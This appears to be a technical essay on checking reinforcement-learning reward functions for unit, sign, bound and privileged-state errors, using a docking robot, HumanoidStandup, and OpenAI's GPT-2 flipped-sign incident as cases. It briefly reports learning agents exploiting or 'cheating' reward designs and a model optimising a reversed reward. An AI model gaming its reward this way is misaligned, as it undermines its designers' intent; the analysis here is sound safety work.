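The heading term in the docking reward should subtract 0.1 per radian, but the calling code supplies degrees. At 30 degrees, the term is therefore −3 instead of the intended −0.052.

Standard dimensional analysis misses this error. An angle in radians is one length (the arc) divided by another (the radius), so its list is all zeros. A degree is $\pi/180$ of a radian, which is also a plain number, so the checker treats the two alike.

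One remedy is to make the radian and the degree separate base units, but this also blocks some correct formulas. The distance a wheel rolls is its radius times the angle it has turned, which would now be in metre-radians instead of metres. Engineers also replace the sine of a small angle with the angle itself, and the checker would reject that too. A milder rule avoids both problems by treating radians as plain numbers and rejecting an angle in degrees unless the designer converts it explicitly, with something like `theta * (pi rad / 180 deg)`.

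Even so, the checker catches the docking error only if it covers the calling code. The designer would declare `theta` in radians, but if untyped Python passes in degrees, the checker can't detect the error. If the simulator or the calling code also declares its output as degrees, the checker rejects the connection.

Unit errors in mature software seem to cluster at such connections. Taylor and colleagues found that most of the new errors their tool uncovered spanned several functions, and they suggest that ordinary testing had already removed errors within a single function. Their tool gets many of its units from the published definition of MAVLink, the message format drones use to communicate with their controllers. MAVLink gives distances in metres in over 450 message fields and in centimetres in 35 others. If a simulator had a similar published list of units, a reward language could check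 its inputs without any work by the designer.

The tool can also find a false declaration by running the drone software in a simulator, recording the values of its variables, and comparing them with quantities whose units are known. If a variable always equals a known quantity times some constant, the constant identifies the variable's unit. For the docking robot, this comparison would show that `theta` is about 57.3 times the simulator's angle in radians. The check requires running the program, so it is no longer static, but a short run is enough.

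### Weights that absorb any unit

The docking reward adds metres of progress, an angle, squared motor commands and the inverse of a distance. The checker should reject this sum under the rule for addition, but whether it does depends on the unit it assigns to a bare number such as 2.0.

If the checker infers units for weights, it never finds a unit error in the sum. It gives the progress weight the unit "per metre", gives the clearance weight the unit "metres", and accepts the result. It would still accept the sum if the designer replaced `d` with a temperature, because it can always infer a weight unit that cancels the unit of the quantity being multiplied.

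The checker can instead treat every bare number as unitless, as F# does with ordinary numeric constants. It then rejects nearly every weighted sum of physical quantities, including the ones that work. The designer has to cancel the units, either by giving the weight units (`2.0 per m * progress`) or by dividing by a reference amount (`2.0 * progress / 1 m`). The cube-lifting reward used the second form. Both forms state how much reward a given amount of the quantity earns, and the checker can compare the units in that statement with those declared for the input.

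Declaring a unit for each weight protects against using the weight with the wrong quantity or after a change of units. It does not catch a badly chosen weight, because 2 per metre and 200 per metre have the same unit. It also depends on the designer working out the unit independently, since copying whatever unit makes an error message disappear only repeats the checker's inference by hand.

### HumanoidStandup: a height divided by a time step

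HumanoidStandup is a standard test task in which a simulated human body starts on the ground and has to stand up. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, the documentation for the current version, gives the reward for each step as

$$w_1\,\frac{z - 0}{dt} + 1 - w_2\,\lVert a \rVert^2 - \text{impact cost},$$

where $z$ is the height of the torso after the action, $dt$ is the time between actions and $a$ is the list of 17 joint torques. The default weights are $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.1$.

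The first term divides a height by a time, so its unit is metres per second, but it isn't a speed. According to the documentation, the term measures how high the body is, not how far it has risen since the last step. The "− 0" looks like the remains of a speed formula in which someone replaced the previous position with zero. An older page, Gym's *Humanoid Standup*, says the division is deliberate and increases the reward slightly to speed up learning.

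The two pages give different time steps for the formula. The newer page uses the time between actions, 0.05 seconds by default. The older page uses the duration of one simulation frame, and there are five frames between actions. With the torso 1.2 metres up, the term is 24 per step with the newer page's time step. With the older page's, it is 120 if one frame lasts 0.01 seconds, as the newer page states. The largest possible torque penalty is $0.1 \times 17 \times 0.4^2 = 0.27$ per step, which is negligible beside either value.

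With the default settings, dividing by 0.05 is the same as multiplying by a weight of 20 per metre, which is harmless until someone changes the time step. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* recommends time steps from 0.01 to 0.1 seconds for users who set up their own robots. Under the newer formula, doubling the step from 0.05 to 0.1 seconds halves the reward for standing at each step. It also halves the number of steps per second, so the standing reward per second falls to a quarter, while the torque penalty per second falls only to half. A user who wanted only coarser control has therefore also reduced the weight on standing relative to saving effort.

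The weights in this environment are numbers without units that the user passes in as settings. If the checker infers their units, it gives $w_1$ the unit "seconds per metre" and accepts the formula. If the designer declares that $w_1$ is reward per metre of height, the term has the unit "per second" and the checker rejects it. The corrected version, 20 per metre times the height, passes with the same declaration. By the standard for prevention, this flaw is caught if the designer declares the weight's unit.

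A stricter rule would make the time step harder to misuse by requiring each term to be either a rate, which the language multiplies by $dt$, or a reward or penalty for a single event. The time penalty in the docking reward would then be 1 per second instead of 0.1 per step, and would stay the same if the step changed. The standing reward would be a rate per second per metre of height.

The impact cost contains a different unit error, which its weight cannot correct because the error occurs before the weight applies. The cost squares and adds the contact forces, which the documentation lists as three forces and three torques for each body part, so it adds squared newtons to squared newton-metres. A unit checker would reject this sum given only the units of the inputs. The error probably does little harm, since the term works as a rough measure of hard contact, but the balance between forces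 and torques depends on the arbitrary choice of the metre as the unit of length. To fix it, the designer would sum the forces and torques separately and give each sum its own weight.

### Money as the unit of reward

Declared weights raise the question of what unit the reward itself should have. Knox and colleagues, who reviewed the driving rewards, proposed money. Every weight then becomes a price. The weights in the docking reward would read as follows:

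| Term | Unit of the quantity | The weight as a price |
|---|---|---|
| progress | metres | pay \$2 for each metre gained |
| heading | radians | charge \$0.10 per radian at every step |
| effort | plain number | pay \$0.20 per step at full throttle |
| clearance | 1 / metres | charge \$0.01 per step at 1 metre from an obstacle, \$0.10 at 10 centimetres |
| slip | metres per second, or a plain ratio | unclear until the designer finds out which |
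| time | steps | charge \$0.10 per step, or \$1 per second |
| collision | events | charge \$5 for each collision |
| docking | events | pay \$10 for each arrival |

Declaring types and units makes several problems easier to see. The designer has to check whether the simulator reports wheel slip as a difference in speed or as a ratio, because engineers use the term for both. The effort line has a sign error that rewards the robot for wasting energy. The designer can compare a \$5 charge for a collision with a repair bill. In the CARLA driving reward, a wrecked car would cost two thousandths of a cent, while each metre of driving would earn a dollar.

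But a person has to notice these things, because each price has a valid unit and the checker accepts them all. Some prices are hard to find. A repair has a market price, but an injury to a pedestrian doesn't, and a designer who has to enter a figure may invent one. Shaping terms have no real price. Nobody would pay a robot to face its dock, for example, and the difficulty of pricing the heading term shows the designer that it isn't part of the true reward.

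Financial software already uses such units. *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis*, by the security auditor Trail of Bits, treats each digital currency as a separate dimension, so adding an amount of one to an amount of another is an error, like adding metres to seconds. It allows an exception for currencies designed to keep nearly the same value, because a plain sum is then a workable approximation. A reward sum needs a similar justification, because adding its terms assumes a fixed exchange rate between comfort, speed and damage.

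### How often unit checkers find real errors in robot software

There seem to be no studies of unit checking on reward functions, but researchers have tried it on robot software, which handles similar quantities. Phys is a tool that guesses units from variable names and from the standard message formats of the Robot Operating System. Canelas and colleagues ran it on 970 files of public code, and it flagged 180 unit mismatches in 115 of them. Two of the researchers then examined the code by hand and sorted the genuine mismatches into eight categories.

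| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | programming slips | storing a change in angle as a rate of turn |
| Unintentional | misused messages | sending a difference in position in a format for velocities |
| Deliberate but avoidable | reused constants | one limit of 0.1 for both forward speed and turning speed |
| Deliberate but avoidable | repurposed fields | sending an angle in an unused height field |
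| Standard practice | two-wheel steering | subtracting a turning speed from a forward speed |
| Standard practice | feedback control | multiplying an angle error by a constant and storing it as a rate of turn |
| Standard practice | geometry written by hand | adding the sine of an angle to a position |
| Standard practice | small-angle approximation | using an angle in place of its sine |

Programming slips were a minority of the mismatches, and the small-angle approximation occurred only once. Many of the other mismatches were intentional. Canelas and colleagues consider those in the "standard practice" group unavoidable in robotics and want checkers to ignore them, because developers stop trusting a tool that keeps flagging correct code as an error.

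"Unavoidable" seems too strong for three of the four standard practices, since each omits a constant or its unit. A robot with two driven wheels turns by running them at different speeds. The correct formula multiplies the turning speed by half the distance between the wheels, which makes the units agree. The constant in a feedback controller has the unit "per second", and the sine in the geometry example stands for a point one metre ahead of the robot. A new reward language could require these units. The researchers' point still holds for existing code, because most of the alarms would lead a developer to add a unit without changing the robot's behaviour. The same is probably true of bare weights in existing reward code.

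SA4U, the drone checker, did better at finding errors that matter. Taylor and colleagues ran it on ArduPilot and PX4, two large open-source drone programs, and found 14 previously unreported errors, none of which Phys detected. SA4U also detected five of six known errors. When the researchers checked its reports for five randomly chosen files, they could confirm 20 of 32, a false-alarm rate of about 38%. A reward language with compulsory declarations should produce fewer false alarms, since many of SA4U's came from wrongly guessed units and from conversion functions it didn't recognise.

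In 12 of the 14 errors, by the paper's list (13 by its text), the software confused frames of reference rather than units. A frame of reference is the coordinate system that a measurement uses, such as one centred on the vehicle or one fixed to the ground. An obstacle might be 3 metres ahead of the sensor but 3.5 metres ahead of the vehicle's centre, and the unit is the same in both cases. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) presents a checker for this kind of error. On 180 robot projects, the checker reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 were real.

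Rewards also depend on coordinate frames. The heading term needs the robot's direction relative to the dock. If the calling code supplied the direction relative to the map instead, still in radians, the robot would learn to face the map's zero direction wherever the dock was. A language that tracks only units would not detect this error. The type would also have to include the frame, so that "angle from dock" and "angle from map" don't match.

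### Sign errors

The plus sign on the effort term in the docking reward makes it reward hard driving. Full throttle earns $0.1 \times (1 + 1) = 0.2$ per step, or 40 over 200 steps, while the docking bonus is only 10. After the time penalty of 20, a robot that drives at full power until the time limit still nets 20, twice the docking bonus. With discounting, the effort term at full throttle still totals about 17.3.

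Unit checks cannot catch a sign error, because a number and its negative have the same unit. Other restrictions can prevent one, and the simplest is to have the compiler set the sign. The designer writes `minimise effort` or `maximise progress` with a non-negative weight, and the compiler adds the minus sign where it is needed. This also protects the reward when a program tunes the weights, because the program can't make a weight negative and turn a penalty into a bonus.

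The HumanoidStandup documentation shows how easily signs become confused without such a rule. It calls the reward for standing up `uph_cost`, although the formula adds it. It also describes the torque penalty as "a negative reward", but the penalty's formula is positive and the total subtracts it. A programmer who followed that description and made the penalty negative would subtract a negative number, and the environment would reward torque. A checker that inferred signs from variable names, as Phys infers units, would raise a false alarm about `uph_cost`.

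A designer could still make the docking error in a language with a `minimise` keyword. The most direct translation of the flawed line is `maximise 0.1 * effort`, which is valid, so by the strict standard the flaw is undetected. A designer is probably less likely to write the wrong word than to type the wrong character, but no experiment seems to have tested that.

A monotonicity check can catch a sign error if the designer declares which way the reward should move when an input grows, for instance that it must never rise with the size of a motor command. The checker applies a few rules to the formula. Adding two rising terms gives a rising term, multiplying by a positive number keeps the direction, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. The square of a motor command rises with the command's size, and the weight of 0.1 is positive, so the effort term rises and the checker rejects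 it. With a weight of −0.1, the term falls and passes.

The same rules accept the clearance term. As the distance $c$ to an obstacle grows, $1/c$ falls, so multiplying it by −0.01 makes the term rise, as the designer wanted. Checking only the term's sign would be less informative, because the term is always negative but still rewards the robot for keeping its distance.

Some quantities have no single desired direction. A car should go faster up to the speed limit but not beyond it, so the designer would have to declare a direction for each range. When one input appears in two terms with opposite effects on the reward, the checker may also be unable to determine the overall direction. The designer then has to resolve the conflict, or the checker has to reject the formula. A language could therefore hardly require a direction for every input, but libraries could supply directions for common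 inputs such as torque and energy use, which designers nearly always want to reduce.

### The flipped sign in a language model's training

The best-known sign error in a published reward comes from research at OpenAI. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue a piece of text in a given style, such as a positive tone. People compared four continuations at a time and picked the best one. From these choices, the researchers trained a second model to give each continuation a score $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the opening text and $y$ the continuation. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise

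$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive weight. The second term, known as the KL penalty, keeps the writing coherent by penalizing the model for producing text that the original would have been much less likely to produce.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would normally have produced gibberish, but according to Ziegler and colleagues, the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so training pushed the model towards the lowest possible scores while keeping its English natural. The researchers had instructed human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent openings. They were asleep during the run and noticed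 the problem only after training had finished.

The buggy reward was probably $-r - \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which fits the reported behaviour. One way to get this formula is to reverse the sign of the whole reward and also of the penalty inside it, so that the two changes to the penalty cancel out. If the bug had reversed each term only once, the result would have been $-r + \beta \log(\pi/\rho)$, which rewards the model for moving away from the original, and the text would have become incoherent.

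The published specification has the right signs, so the error arose in the code that implemented it. Neither the paper nor OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), which describes the same error, shows the faulty line. Whether a restricted language would have helped depends on where that line was.

Suppose first that the sign error was in the code that combined the score with the penalty. In a restricted language, that code would be the specification itself: maximise the score, and minimise the penalty with a non-negative weight. Reorganising the surrounding program would not change those two lines. If someone did edit them and flipped the sign of the score, the checker would reject the change, provided the specification declared that the reward must rise with the score.

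The bug could also have been in the training code that received the finished reward. Some optimisers maximise a reward and others minimise a cost, so a programmer switching between them adds or removes a minus sign. A checker that reads only the reward specification would have missed a sign error there. To catch it, the training library would need separate types for rewards and costs, so that passing one in place of the other is an error. Even then, the library's own conversion between the two would need the correct sign.

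A third possibility is that the scoring model had learned its scores upside down. This is unlikely, because the sign of the KL penalty changed too, and that penalty doesn't pass through the scoring model. The paper does print a formula that would cause such an error. It gives the loss, which training minimizes, as the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the raters' choice. Minimizing this would teach the model to give the preferred text the lowest score, so the formula needs a minus sign in front. The omission is probably only a misprint, since nothing connects the formula to the incident and the researchers' other runs learned the right preferences. A reward language can declare that a higher score is better, but it can't check whether a trained network's scores follow that rule.

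A restricted language would thus have prevented the error in the first case but not in the second or third. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any human rater halt the training, a safeguard modelled on the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the assembly line. A short test before the run would also work. The programmer uses the whole system, from scoring to training, to train the model for a few steps on a task with one obviously good answer and one obviously bad one. If the bad answer becomes more likely, a sign is wrong somewhere in the code.

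## Bounds: catching terms that can grow without limit

The clearance term in the docking reward, `-0.01 / c`, has the right sign and passes a unit check once its weight has a unit, but the penalty grows without limit as the robot approaches an obstacle. It subtracts 0.01 at 1 metre, 10 at 1 millimetre and 10,000 at 1 micrometre. By comparison, docking adds 10, a collision subtracts 5, and the time penalty for a full episode is 20. A single step at 1 micrometre therefore outweighs the rest of the episode hundreds of times over.

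At contact, `c` is zero, so the code divides by zero. Plain Python stops with an error, which is the better outcome. The array libraries that most training code uses return minus infinity instead, and training continues. Subtracting infinity from infinity then gives NaN ("not a number"), the marker for an invalid result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad step can turn every weight in a neural network into NaN.

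Large finite values also do damage. A typical value network learns by reducing the squared difference between its estimate and a target, so the size of each correction is proportional to that difference. A reward of −10,000 therefore produces a correction thousands of times larger than an ordinary step does. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such large gradients can dominate a value network that serves several reward functions of different scales. The error can also spread, because the estimate for one state is used in the target for the state before it. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists targets that amplify value estimates among the causes of instability.

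Testing on sample states is a poor way to find this flaw. If a designer tries 10,000 random distances between 0 and 5 metres, the smallest will typically be about half a millimetre, so the worst reward in the test will be around −20. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) describes a way to estimate reward bounds from samples with high confidence, but it requires a limit on how steeply the reward can change, and $1/c$ has no such limit near zero.

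### Interval analysis of the docking reward

The method that gave the cube-lifting reward its range of 0 to 8 is interval analysis. For $x$ in $[x_1, x_2]$ and $y$ in $[y_1, y_2]$, the main rules are:

- $x + y$ lies in $[x_1 + y_1,\; x_2 + y_2]$.
- $x - y$ lies in $[x_1 - y_2,\; x_2 - y_1]$.
- $xy$ lies between the smallest and the largest of $x_1y_1$, $x_1y_2$, $x_2y_1$ and $x_2y_2$.
- $1/y$ lies in $[1/y_2,\; 1/y_1]$, provided that $[y_1, y_2]$ does not contain zero. If it does, the checker rejects the expression.

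If the designer declares that `c` runs from 0 to 5 metres, the range of the divisor in the clearance term includes zero, so the checker rejects the term. The checker needs no declaration beyond the required range, so the verdict is "rejected".

A simple repair is $-0.01/(c + 0.01)$. The divisor now lies in [0.01, 5.01] and the term in about [−1, −0.002], so the checker accepts it.

| Distance to obstacle | Original term | Repaired term |
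|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −0.01 | −0.0099 |
| 10 cm | −0.1 | −0.091 |
| 1 cm | −1 | −0.5 |
| 1 mm | −10 | −0.91 |
| 1 µm | −10,000 | −0.9999 |
| 0 | division by zero | −1 |

The repair barely changes the penalty at ordinary distances, and a near miss now always incurs a smaller penalty per step than a crash. However, programmers often add a tiny constant, such as $10^{-6}$, just to avoid dividing by zero. The term is then still bounded, but only at −10,000. A useful language would require the designer to state a limit for each term, not merely check that some limit exists.

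Here are the ranges for the whole reward, with the clearance term repaired:

| Term | Declared inputs | Range of the term |
|---|---|---|
| progress | both distances from 0 to 10 m | 0 to 20 |
| heading | −π to π radians | −0.31 to 0 |
| effort | each command from −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| clearance | 0 to 5 m | −1 to −0.002 |
| slip | none, so the designer clips it to 0 to 2 | −1 to 0 |
| time | none | −0.1 |
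| collision | a flag | −5 to 0 |
| docking | distance from 0 to 10 m | 0 to 10 |

Tools for similar languages already do this. *pyRDDLGym* (2022) presents software for RDDL, a declarative language in which the reward is an expression over named variables. The software now includes an interval analyser that bounds the reward at each step. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 174 steel-rolling controllers written by a language model. Interval analysis was one of the audit's five layers, and the whole audit took a median of 0.05 seconds per controller. It checked the code that chooses actions, not the reward, but the arithmetic is the same.

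### False alarms when a variable appears twice

The table's upper bound of 20 for the progress term is too loose. The term could reach 20 only if the robot crossed 10 metres in a tenth of a second, but the robot's top speed is 1 metre per second, so the true maximum is 0.2. The bound is too high because it treats the old and new distances as independent. The designer can fix this by making the distance gained in one step a separate input with a range of −0.1 to 0.1 metres.

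The same thing happens when one variable appears twice in a formula. If the designer writes a squared motor command as `u * u`, the multiplication rule gives [−1, 1], because the checker allows one copy to be −1 while the other is 1. It would then reject `1 / (1 + u * u)` because the computed range of the divisor includes zero, even though the divisor is never below 1. Writing `u**2` avoids the problem if the checker has a separate rule for squares.

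Sometimes the designer has to rearrange the formula. A clearance reward of $c/(c + 0.01)$ never reaches 1, but the rules give it an upper bound of 500. The equivalent formula $1 - 0.01/(c + 0.01)$ contains `c` only once, so the checker finds the exact range. A checker can also split each input range into small pieces and analyse each combination separately, but splitting eight inputs into ten pieces each gives 100 million combinations.

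### Wrong input ranges

A designer who believes the robot never gets closer than 5 centimetres to anything might declare `c` from 0.05 to 5 metres. The original clearance term then passes, with a worst value of −0.2. But the proof holds only for the declared range, so it doesn't cover the robot touching a wall. Some simulators also report overlapping objects as a negative distance. At −1 millimetre, the original term would add 10 to the reward instead of reducing it.

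Siboni and colleagues ran into both kinds of error. Several of their controllers crashed when the equipment ran at a setting outside the audited ranges. The audit tool was also at first based on wrong assumptions about which actions the environment allowed, so 22 controllers appeared to break rules that they obeyed.

The language can reduce the risk by testing every input against its declared range during training and stopping the run when a value falls outside it. This check would also catch the heading error in the docking reward, even if the code that supplies the angle is untyped. With a declared range of −π to π, training would stop as soon as the robot faced more than about 3 degrees away from the dock.

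### Rewards that are bounded by construction

Designers can avoid most of this analysis by building rewards from functions whose output is always bounded. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) does this for a widely used set of simulated control tasks. Its function `tolerance(x, bounds, margin)` returns 1 when `x` lies inside a target interval. Outside the interval, the value falls smoothly and reaches a chosen level at a distance of `margin`. Without a margin, it drops immediately to 0.

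The output lies between 0 and 1 for any number `x`. Averages and products of such outputs stay in that range, but sums may not. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) adds a penalty to the suite's rewards equal to the total size of all the motor commands, each between −1 and 1. The suite's running cheetah has six motors, so before any weighting, its combined reward ranges from −6 to 1, and the penalty for full effort is six times the maximum reward for speed.

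For the docking robot, the clearance penalty could be

```
-0.1 * (1 - tolerance(c, bounds=(0.3, inf), margin=0.3))
```

This penalty is zero beyond 30 centimetres and never exceeds 0.1 per step. It needs no declared range for `c`, so the bound doesn't depend on the designer declaring one honestly, but there is also one less chance to notice mistakes. If the sensor driver supplies centimetres instead of metres, nearly every reading exceeds 0.3 and the penalty is almost always zero, with no error message.

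Other environments leave the range open. Gym, for many years the standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, declares a reward range of minus infinity to infinity unless the designer narrows it. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Humanoid* declares infinite limits for both parts of its reward, forward speed and the control cost of the action. The control cost probably doesn't need infinite limits. If it is the sum of squared commands, as in HumanoidStandup, it cannot exceed 2.72, because there are 17 commands of at most 0.4 in magnitude.

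A name is no substitute for a check. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* adapts the suite's humanoid tasks to another simulator, and each task has a function called `compute_normalized_dense_reward`. The versions for standing and walking multiply tolerance outputs and stay between 0 and 1. The version for running is

$$0.1\,\bigl(5 + 1.25\,v - 0.1 \textstyle\sum a_i^2\bigr),$$

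where $v$ is the forward speed and the $a_i$ are the motor commands. It exceeds 1 at a little over 4 metres per second and has no upper limit. A checker would reject it if the function's type promised a value between 0 and 1.

The walking version stays in range, but it averages the walking score with a constant 1, so a robot that stands still without falling collects at least half of the maximum. Checking bounds cannot show whether that is a sensible trade-off. Tassa and colleagues, whose benchmark rewards are all bounded, still ran learning agents on every task and revised the tasks until they were satisfied that the agents weren't cheating.

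### A bound on each step and a bound on the return

With the progress range corrected, the docking reward lies between about −7.4 and 10.3 on every step. Over 200 steps, the undiscounted return therefore lies between about −1,480 and 2,060. This bound is valid but loose, because it allows for a docking or a collision on every step. Tightening it requires telling the checker which events end the episode. The checker could then also compare the different endings.

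Even when the reward for each step is bounded, the total return can grow without limit. With no time limit or discount, a robot that earns 0.2 per step for hard driving eventually collects more than any fixed bonus. In the CARLA driving reward, the small amounts given for distance likewise add up to far more than the penalties for a crash.

The learning algorithm may also add something to the reward. Many algorithms pay the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied, measured by the entropy of its policy. If the reward never exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives the bound

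$$\frac{r_{\max} + \lambda \log A}{1 - \gamma}$$

on the optimal value, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\lambda$ the weight of the bonus. With $r_{\max} = 1$, four actions, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is about 128 instead of 100. TorchLean's *Float32 Interval Diagnostics for RL* applies interval arithmetic to the training formulas themselves, including the discounted return, and flags results that overflow.

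If the environment's dynamics are also written in the restricted language, the checker can track the possible states step by step. pyRDDLGym demonstrates this on a reservoir problem with ten steps. For a policy that releases a tenth of the water at each step, the return lies between −6,000 and 18,861. The lower bound is uninformative because the model's random variables can take arbitrarily extreme values. Ignoring the most extreme 5% at each end narrows the range to −1,529 to 8,799, but the return is then no longer guaranteed to fall within it.

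### Clipping and rescaling after the fact

A programmer can clip the finished reward instead of bounding its terms. For its early Atari agents, DeepMind replaced every positive change in score with 1 and every negative change with −1, so that one set of training parameters would work for games with very different scoring. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a ghost (at least 200 points) then counted the same as eating a dot (10 points).

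Clipping bounds the reward but can change which policy is best. With only the time, collision and docking terms of the docking reward, and no discounting, docking on step 50 returns 5 and crashing on the first step returns −5.1. If each step's reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, docking returns −3.9 and crashing returns −1, so the robot does better by crashing at once. Dividing the whole reward by 10.3 would also bring it within that range without changing the ranking of policies, but the programmer has to work out the bound before choosing the divisor.

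Reward clipping has nevertheless worked well in practice. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) tested a set of stabilising techniques on PPO, a common learning algorithm. With reward clipping, PPO performed about equally well whether or not it used the techniques. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the lost performance, but PPO still did slightly worse than it had with clipping.

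A gentler alternative compresses large values without making them equal. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.rl_utils.value_rescale* implements such a function for value estimates, which it credits to a 2018 paper on Atari:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x| + 1} - 1\right) + 0.01x.$$

The function maps 10 to about 2.4 and 10,000 to about 199. It has an inverse, so the algorithm can recover the original values, but it has no upper limit and cannot make an infinite reward finite.

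Many programs instead divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. *Arithmetic Actor Heads and Training Stabilization for Out-of-Distribution Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and never lets the divisor fall below $10^{-6}$, which would still allow rewards to grow a millionfold. The paper tests this setting only together with five others, so the setting's individual effect is unknown. Rescaling code can also have bugs that no check of the reward specification would find. In Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, the reward normaliser for single environments behaved differently from the one for batches until April 2026, according to its release notes.

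### Bounds that weaken the learning signal

A bounded function has to flatten out somewhere, and where it is flat the agent gets no signal about whether it is improving. Some shapes available for the tolerance function reach exactly 0 at the margin. Others, as *dm_control* (2020) shows, stay slightly above 0 at any distance, so they keep some signal everywhere, though it is very faint far from the target.

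A controller for the DIII-D fusion experiment, described in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), combines a gradual slope with a cutoff. Each part of its reward depends on a distance $\Delta$ between the plasma's actual and intended shape, and with the published settings the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{2}{1 + 19^{\Delta / 8\,\text{cm}}}.$$

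The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.1 at 8 centimetres and about 0.006 at 16 centimetres. Beyond that distance the episode ends, so the agent spends no time where the reward is almost flat.

The clearest recent evidence on this trade-off comes from language models. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to answer a question only if its chance of being right exceeds a target $p$ given in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-p/(1-p)$. For a model that is right with probability $q$, the expected reward for answering is

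$$q - (1-q)\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q-p}{1-p},$$

which is positive exactly when $q$ exceeds $p$. The penalty is 9 at a target of 0.9, 99 at 0.99, and grows without limit as the target approaches 1.

An interval checker would reject this formula if the designer declared that $p$ ranges from 0 to 1. In their training runs, He and colleagues used only targets up to 0.9, and the checker would accept the formula for that range, where the penalty is at most 9. Training with this bounded penalty was still unstable, and the share of questions the model declined to answer fluctuated sharply. A finite bound therefore doesn't guarantee stable training when some prompts carry much larger rewards than others.

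Multiplying all three rewards by $1 - p$ leaves the best decision unchanged and keeps every reward between −1 and 1, whatever the target. But with this version the model hardly learned to respond to the target. At a target of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer fell from 9 to 0.9, which the researchers think was too weak a signal for learning when to decline. Starting with the original rewards and gradually moving to the scaled ones worked better. The evidence comes mainly from training curves for one small model, and the final benchmark scores differed little between the versions.

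## Limits on what a reward may read: privileged simulator state

The slip term in the docking reward, `-0.5 * sim.wheel_slip`, can pass a unit check and a bounds check once the designer gives its weight a unit and clips the slip. However, wheel slip is privileged simulator state, meaning that the simulator calculates it exactly but the real robot's sensors do not supply it.

Programmers use privileged simulator state in reward code because it is the easiest data to read. To advance a simulated robot by one step, a physics simulator must compute the position and velocity of every body and the force at every contact. These values are already in memory, free of noise, and one function call retrieves them. Estimating a body's position from a simulated camera image would be slower and less accurate.

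UniLab, a library of simulated robot tasks, includes one in which a four-legged robot rears up on its hind legs. Before weighting, one reward term is $e^{-|0.53 - h|/0.1}$, where $h$ is the exact height of the torso in metres. Other terms use the exact velocity of the body and the forces on the feet. The code gets the height from a function called `get_sensor_data`, but this function returns the robot's true position in the simulated world, so the word "sensor" in a program is poor evidence that a real robot could measure the value.

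Slip terms, which penalise feet that slide during contact, are also common. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies each foot's contact with the ground by the foot's velocity and weights the result by −2. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) also uses a slip term.

### Rewards used only in simulation

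A trained robot runs its policy without the reward, so if all the training takes place in simulation, the reward can use anything the simulator calculates, which is often an advantage. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes a flying robot that learns to land on its wheels. Its reward penalises hard impacts because the simulator measures contact forces accurately, and the researchers then transferred the policy to a real robot. The robot doesn't need a force sensor to land softly, since the impact depends largely on how it approaches the ground.

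Sometimes even the policy can use privileged state temporarily. In *X-Sim* (2025), a simulated robot learns from exact object positions, and its movements then become training examples for a policy that sees only images. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models learned simulated robot tasks faster with access to the exact state. A model with this access could also coach one without it through verbal hints.

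Many training methods use a value network, also called a critic, which the finished robot doesn't need. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) gives the policy only what the hardware can measure, but also gives the critic quantities available only in the simulator. A rule against reading any privileged state would therefore forbid much common and useful practice.

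### Rewards used on a real robot

The slip term does not work when training continues on hardware, or when an engineer wants to monitor the reward of a robot in service. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three real robots. One of them, an arm, had to lift a cube to a goal. Its reward depends on the cube's position, but its policy receives only a small greyscale image, the gripper's position and how far the gripper is open. The training system therefore needs its own estimate of where the cube is.

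Another of their robots, a small race car that has to park, has a reward much like the docking reward without the slip term. It adds reward for progress toward the goal and for being within 0.3 metres of it, and subtracts reward for effort and for abrupt changes in the car's commands. Measurements of the car's position and a record of its commands are enough to calculate this reward.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, had to find a substitute for a quantity that a simulator supplies directly. They wanted a small humanoid to walk at a target speed $v^*$ and used the reward

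$$r = e^{-100\,(v - v^*)^2},$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed in metres per second. In simulation, $v$ is the robot's velocity through the world. The real robot walked on a treadmill, where its torso stays in roughly the same place, so even a motion-tracking system would report a velocity near zero. At a target of 0.15 metres per second, the reward would stay at about 0.11 however well the robot walked.

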